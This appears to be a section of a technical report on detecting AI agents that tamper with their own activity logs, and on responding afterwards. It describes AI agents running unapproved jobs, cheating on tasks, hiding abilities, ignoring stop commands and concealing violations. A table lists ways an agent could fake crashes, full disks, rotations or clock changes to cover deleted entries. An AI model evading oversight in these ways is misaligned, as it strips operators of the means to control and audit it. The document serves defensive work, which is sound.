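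Blass and Noubir's system, SLiC, encrypts log entries and shuffles their order so that an attacker can't tell which are the newest. This fails against an insider who can read the log after each new entry, because the insider can save an old version, restore it later and claim that the machine crashed. An agent that works on the host all week may be able to do this.

Avizheh and colleagues use two keys, held in a small protected memory that the attacker can't read until taking over the machine. One key changes with every entry, and a slower one changes at random, on average once every m entries. The timing of the slow key's changes depends on the key itself, so someone watching the log can't predict it. After a crash, the verifier recomputes both series of keys from the starting secrets and checks whether the slow key found on the host fits a log of that length. In the paper's example, with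 11 entries on disk and room for 4 in memory, the slow key must be the third or fourth in its series. If an attacker had cut a much longer log back to 11 entries, the slow key would probably be later in the series than that.

An accidental crash rarely destroys both keys. If α is the chance that a crash destroys a key during an update, the chance of losing both is α<sup>2</sup>/m. With α = 0.1 and m = 10, that is one crash in 1,000, so if both keys are gone, the verifier has good reason to suspect an attack.

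The attacker might instead leave the slow key alone and hope that it still fits the shortened log. For an attacker who removes ℓ entries beyond the cs that a crash could explain, the chance of success is at most

(1 − 1/m)<sup>ℓ</sup> × 1/(⌊cs/m⌋ + 1)

where ⌊cs/m⌋ is cs/m rounded down. With m = 10 and cs = 4, this limit is 90% for one extra entry, 12% for 20 and 0.5% for 50. The scheme is therefore good at exposing the loss of a long stretch of activity but poor at exposing the loss of one short job. Changing the slow key more often helps. With m = 2, the limit for one extra entry falls to 17%, but an honest crash would then destroy both keys once in 200 times instead of once in 1,000. The researchers suggest using several slow keys that change at different rates to get around this trade-off.

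They also argue that if no key survives in a trustworthy state, nobody can tell from the host alone whether an accident or an attack occurred. With an off-host copy, the operator can recover the missing entries in either case.

Crashes are only one innocent explanation for a broken or incomplete log.

| Cause | What an accident leaves | How an agent could imitate it | What helps tell them apart |
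|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | the newest entries are missing | delete entries, then crash the host | the collector's entry count and the hypervisor's record of restarts |
| Full disk | new entries stop while the host keeps running | fill the disk before starting job C | disk-space readings stored elsewhere, and a separate volume for the log |
| Log rotation | the oldest entries are gone or the chain starts again | delete a file and blame the rotation program | a first entry in each new file that carries the old file's head and count, with a copy off the host |
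| Clock change | times jump or run backwards | date job C to the following week | entry numbers and the collector's arrival times |

The agent may have caused even a genuine crash. The operator should therefore query the cluster to find out what ran during the gap as well as what caused it. If nothing ran, the operator can start a new section of the log with an entry that explains the break. If job C ran, the operator should investigate the overrun regardless of what happened to the host.

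If the log has the right number of entries and its chain verifies, but its head differs from a genuine anchor, someone almost certainly rewrote it, because a crash doesn't recompute fingerprints.

### What to do after a failed check

The response should depend on how strong the evidence is and how much the agent could still use. A few missing entries after a known restart may need only an alert and a second look. A rewritten log or an unapproved job justifies the full sequence:

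1. *Alert* someone outside the team that runs the agent, and repeat the check from another machine.
2. *Preserve copies* of the broken log, the host's disk and memory, the collector's entries and the anchors.
3. *Freeze credentials* so that the agent can't start new jobs or reach the off-host records.
4. *Stop the agent* and any jobs it has started elsewhere.
5. *Rebuild the account* from records that the agent couldn't change.

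Freezing credentials before taking a snapshot might warn the agent, and resetting a container can destroy the latest part of its record. If the hypervisor can take a snapshot in a minute, waiting for it uses at most 0.13 GPU-hours on eight GPUs. The freeze should come first if copying would take hours.

The stop has to work from outside the agent. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a Meta researcher whose OpenClaw agent began deleting her email in bulk. She sent it several stop commands from her phone, but it continued until she terminated the process herself. The market research firm IDC (2026) reports that 35% of security leaders can't shut down a rogue agent once it is deployed.

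Stopping the process does not by itself remove the agent's access. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?* (2026) notes that a deleted agent's service accounts may remain active, along with jobs it scheduled for the following week. A token it shared with other programs is especially hard to revoke, because doing so may break those programs too. The article recommends using short-lived credentials limited to one action and testing for any remaining access after shutdown.

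*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work for agents that act very fast or take irreversible actions. Used GPU-hours, for example, cannot be recovered, so stopping the agent only limits further loss.

To rebuild the week's record, the operator takes the jobs and hours from the cluster, the approvals from the authorisation server and the tokens from the model provider. The operator should put the result in a new log, marked as a reconstruction, and leave the broken log unchanged. Routine clean-up needs to stop during this work, because it can overwrite the prompts and delete the logs that would explain a decision. If several agents cooperated, the investigator needs records from all of them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an Australian government analysis, notes that no single log captures the full chain of reasoning in such cases.

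Reading the records can take longer than stopping the agent. At one action a minute, a person would need 12 days nonstop to read the roughly 17,600 actions recovered after the Hugging Face attack. Zhang and colleagues found that screening traces first and fully auditing only the suspicious parts cut token use by 82% and 86% in two simulated systems without losing any detections. But some models refuse to read harmful material. In the same study, the provider's safety filter rejected 15 of 347 requests from the screened audit, and 14 of that audit's 59 detections were based only on such a rejection. An operator should find out before an incident whether its chosen model will process the logs.

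### What false alarms cost

Suppose a failed check automatically freezes all of the agent's work until someone investigates half an hour later. The freeze saves up to 4 GPU-hours if the alarm is real and wastes up to 4 GPU-hours of approved work if it is false. Considering only GPU time, an automatic freeze is therefore worthwhile only if at least half the alarms are real. A longer response time increases both figures equally, so the threshold stays the same. Blocking new jobs while letting approved ones finish is a better automatic first step because it wastes less GPU time when the alarm is false.

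More frequent chain checks don't necessarily produce more false alarms, because a crash breaks the chain only once. But when a model reviews the content of the logs, it wrongly flags a share of them, so more reviews mean more false alarms. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested models as auditors on transcripts of agents' work. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the strongest caught nearly all cases of agents cheating on a task and around 80% of cases where an agent hid its abilities. An operator who used such a reviewer on 100 well-behaved agents every six hours would get 140 false alarms a week. Hourly reviews would produce 840, which would take 420 hours to investigate at half an hour each.

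That workload would lengthen the response time and could cancel the benefit of checking more often. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a model of a regulator and a firm. When people have to review what an AI monitor flags, partial investment in monitoring can congest the review process instead of deterring violations, and the false-positive rate matters as much as the detection rate. Hall and Thompson consider the models they tested useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not for catching nearly every case.

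Waiting for more evidence makes exposure more likely, but it also delays the restriction, which weakens the deterrent. In an example from *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026), each noisy signal has a 40% chance of exposing a certain kind of misconduct, so n signals expose it with probability 1 − (3/5)<sup>n</sup>, or 78% for three signals. If the agent values each later period at 90% of the one before, the deterrent is strongest when the restriction follows three signals. This reasoning applies to ambiguous evidence, such as a reviewer's opinion, but a mismatch with a genuine anchor is strong enough to act on alone.

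### Audits that teach agents to hide

More frequent audits can deter some violations while making the remaining ones harder to detect, according to a theoretical model in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, an October 2026 working paper by the economists Gans and Holden. In the model, the agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action, and decides how much to conceal the unauthorised one, for instance by rewriting a command history. The provider commits to a lottery that determines which evaluator checks the agent, and the agent knows the odds. The provider also sets the penalty as part of the agent's training objective.

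A simplified version shows how this works. Let g be the agent's gain from a violation, k the cost of concealing it, p the chance of an audit, q the chance that an audit still finds the evidence and S the penalty. Violating is then worth

g − k − p × q × S

and obeying the rules is worth zero. Suppose the penalty is 100, and that for a cost of 4 the agent can reduce q from 1 to 0.1. The table follows two agents with different gains.

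| Chance of an audit | Agent that would gain 5 | Agent that would gain 10 | Chance of catching an agent that violates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | violates openly | violates openly | 4% |
| 20% | obeys | violates and conceals it | 2% |
| over 60% | obeys | obeys | no violations |

Raising the audit rate from 4% to 20% deters one agent but halves the chance of catching the other. So an operator who sees fewer detections after adding audits can't conclude that fewer agents are breaking the rules. Gans and Holden show that the harm an undeterred agent causes to others can also rise.

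A larger penalty can make up for rare audits. With a penalty of 1,000 in the example, auditing just over 6% of the time deters both agents. Gans and Holden find that rare, random audits can deter every type of agent if evidence survives concealment, the agent can't learn in advance whether it will be audited, and the penalty can exceed the loss of the task's reward.

If the second agent can erase all the evidence for 4, q is zero and the violation is worth 6 to it, no matter how large the penalty is or how often audits happen. An agent with administrator access may be in this position if the only log is on its host. In that case, sending entries off the host matters more than adding audits.

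Deterrence also weakens if an agent can learn the audit schedule. If the second agent could pay 2 to find out whether an audit was coming, it would break the rules only when no audit was coming. To deter it, the operator would then have to audit at least 80% of the time, and a larger penalty wouldn't lower that figure.

Gans and Holden apply the model to the July incident. The worst the agents expected was to lose credit for a task that many of them couldn't complete legitimately, so by that reasoning cheating was never worse than stopping. Giving credit for stopping would have reduced the gain from cheating. Gans and Holden conclude that evidence of the main violation survived the attempts to alter it, but that the penalty was too small and that the grader was worth learning about because it was fixed in advance.

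The paper has not been peer reviewed and doesn't measure how agents respond to audits. It acknowledges that a nominal penalty may not change an AI agent's preferences, and that an agent may lose nothing by concealing a violation if it uses the provider's resources to do so. An operator who buys access to a finished model usually can't set penalties in its training, so the advice about protecting evidence and reducing the gain from violations is more useful to them.

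To test the main prediction, researchers could give agents the same tasks under different, randomly assigned audit rates, tell them the rates, and keep a complete record out of their reach. They would measure how often agents broke the rules, how often they concealed it, and how many violations the audits caught. The model predicts that agents will commit fewer violations at higher audit rates but conceal at least as large a share of them. Some runs should let agents erase the evidence auditors see, because the model predicts that higher penalties fail under that condition.

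Existing experiments address parts of this question. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) measured cheating and concealment separately and recorded all actions outside the agents' container. Kimi K3 cheated about as often as Qwen but clearly explained the conflict in 84% of its cheating episodes, while Gemini 3.6 Flash never clearly explained it. The agents couldn't alter the logs, so the experiment didn't test whether they would have erased evidence. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), telling agents that a human auditor reviewed their chat doubled the number of posts about their own tasks, many of which reported a problem with a test. Cheating fell slightly, but that comparison was exploratory. These agents may have treated the auditor as someone to report to, which is not an option in Gans and Holden's choice between obeying and hiding.
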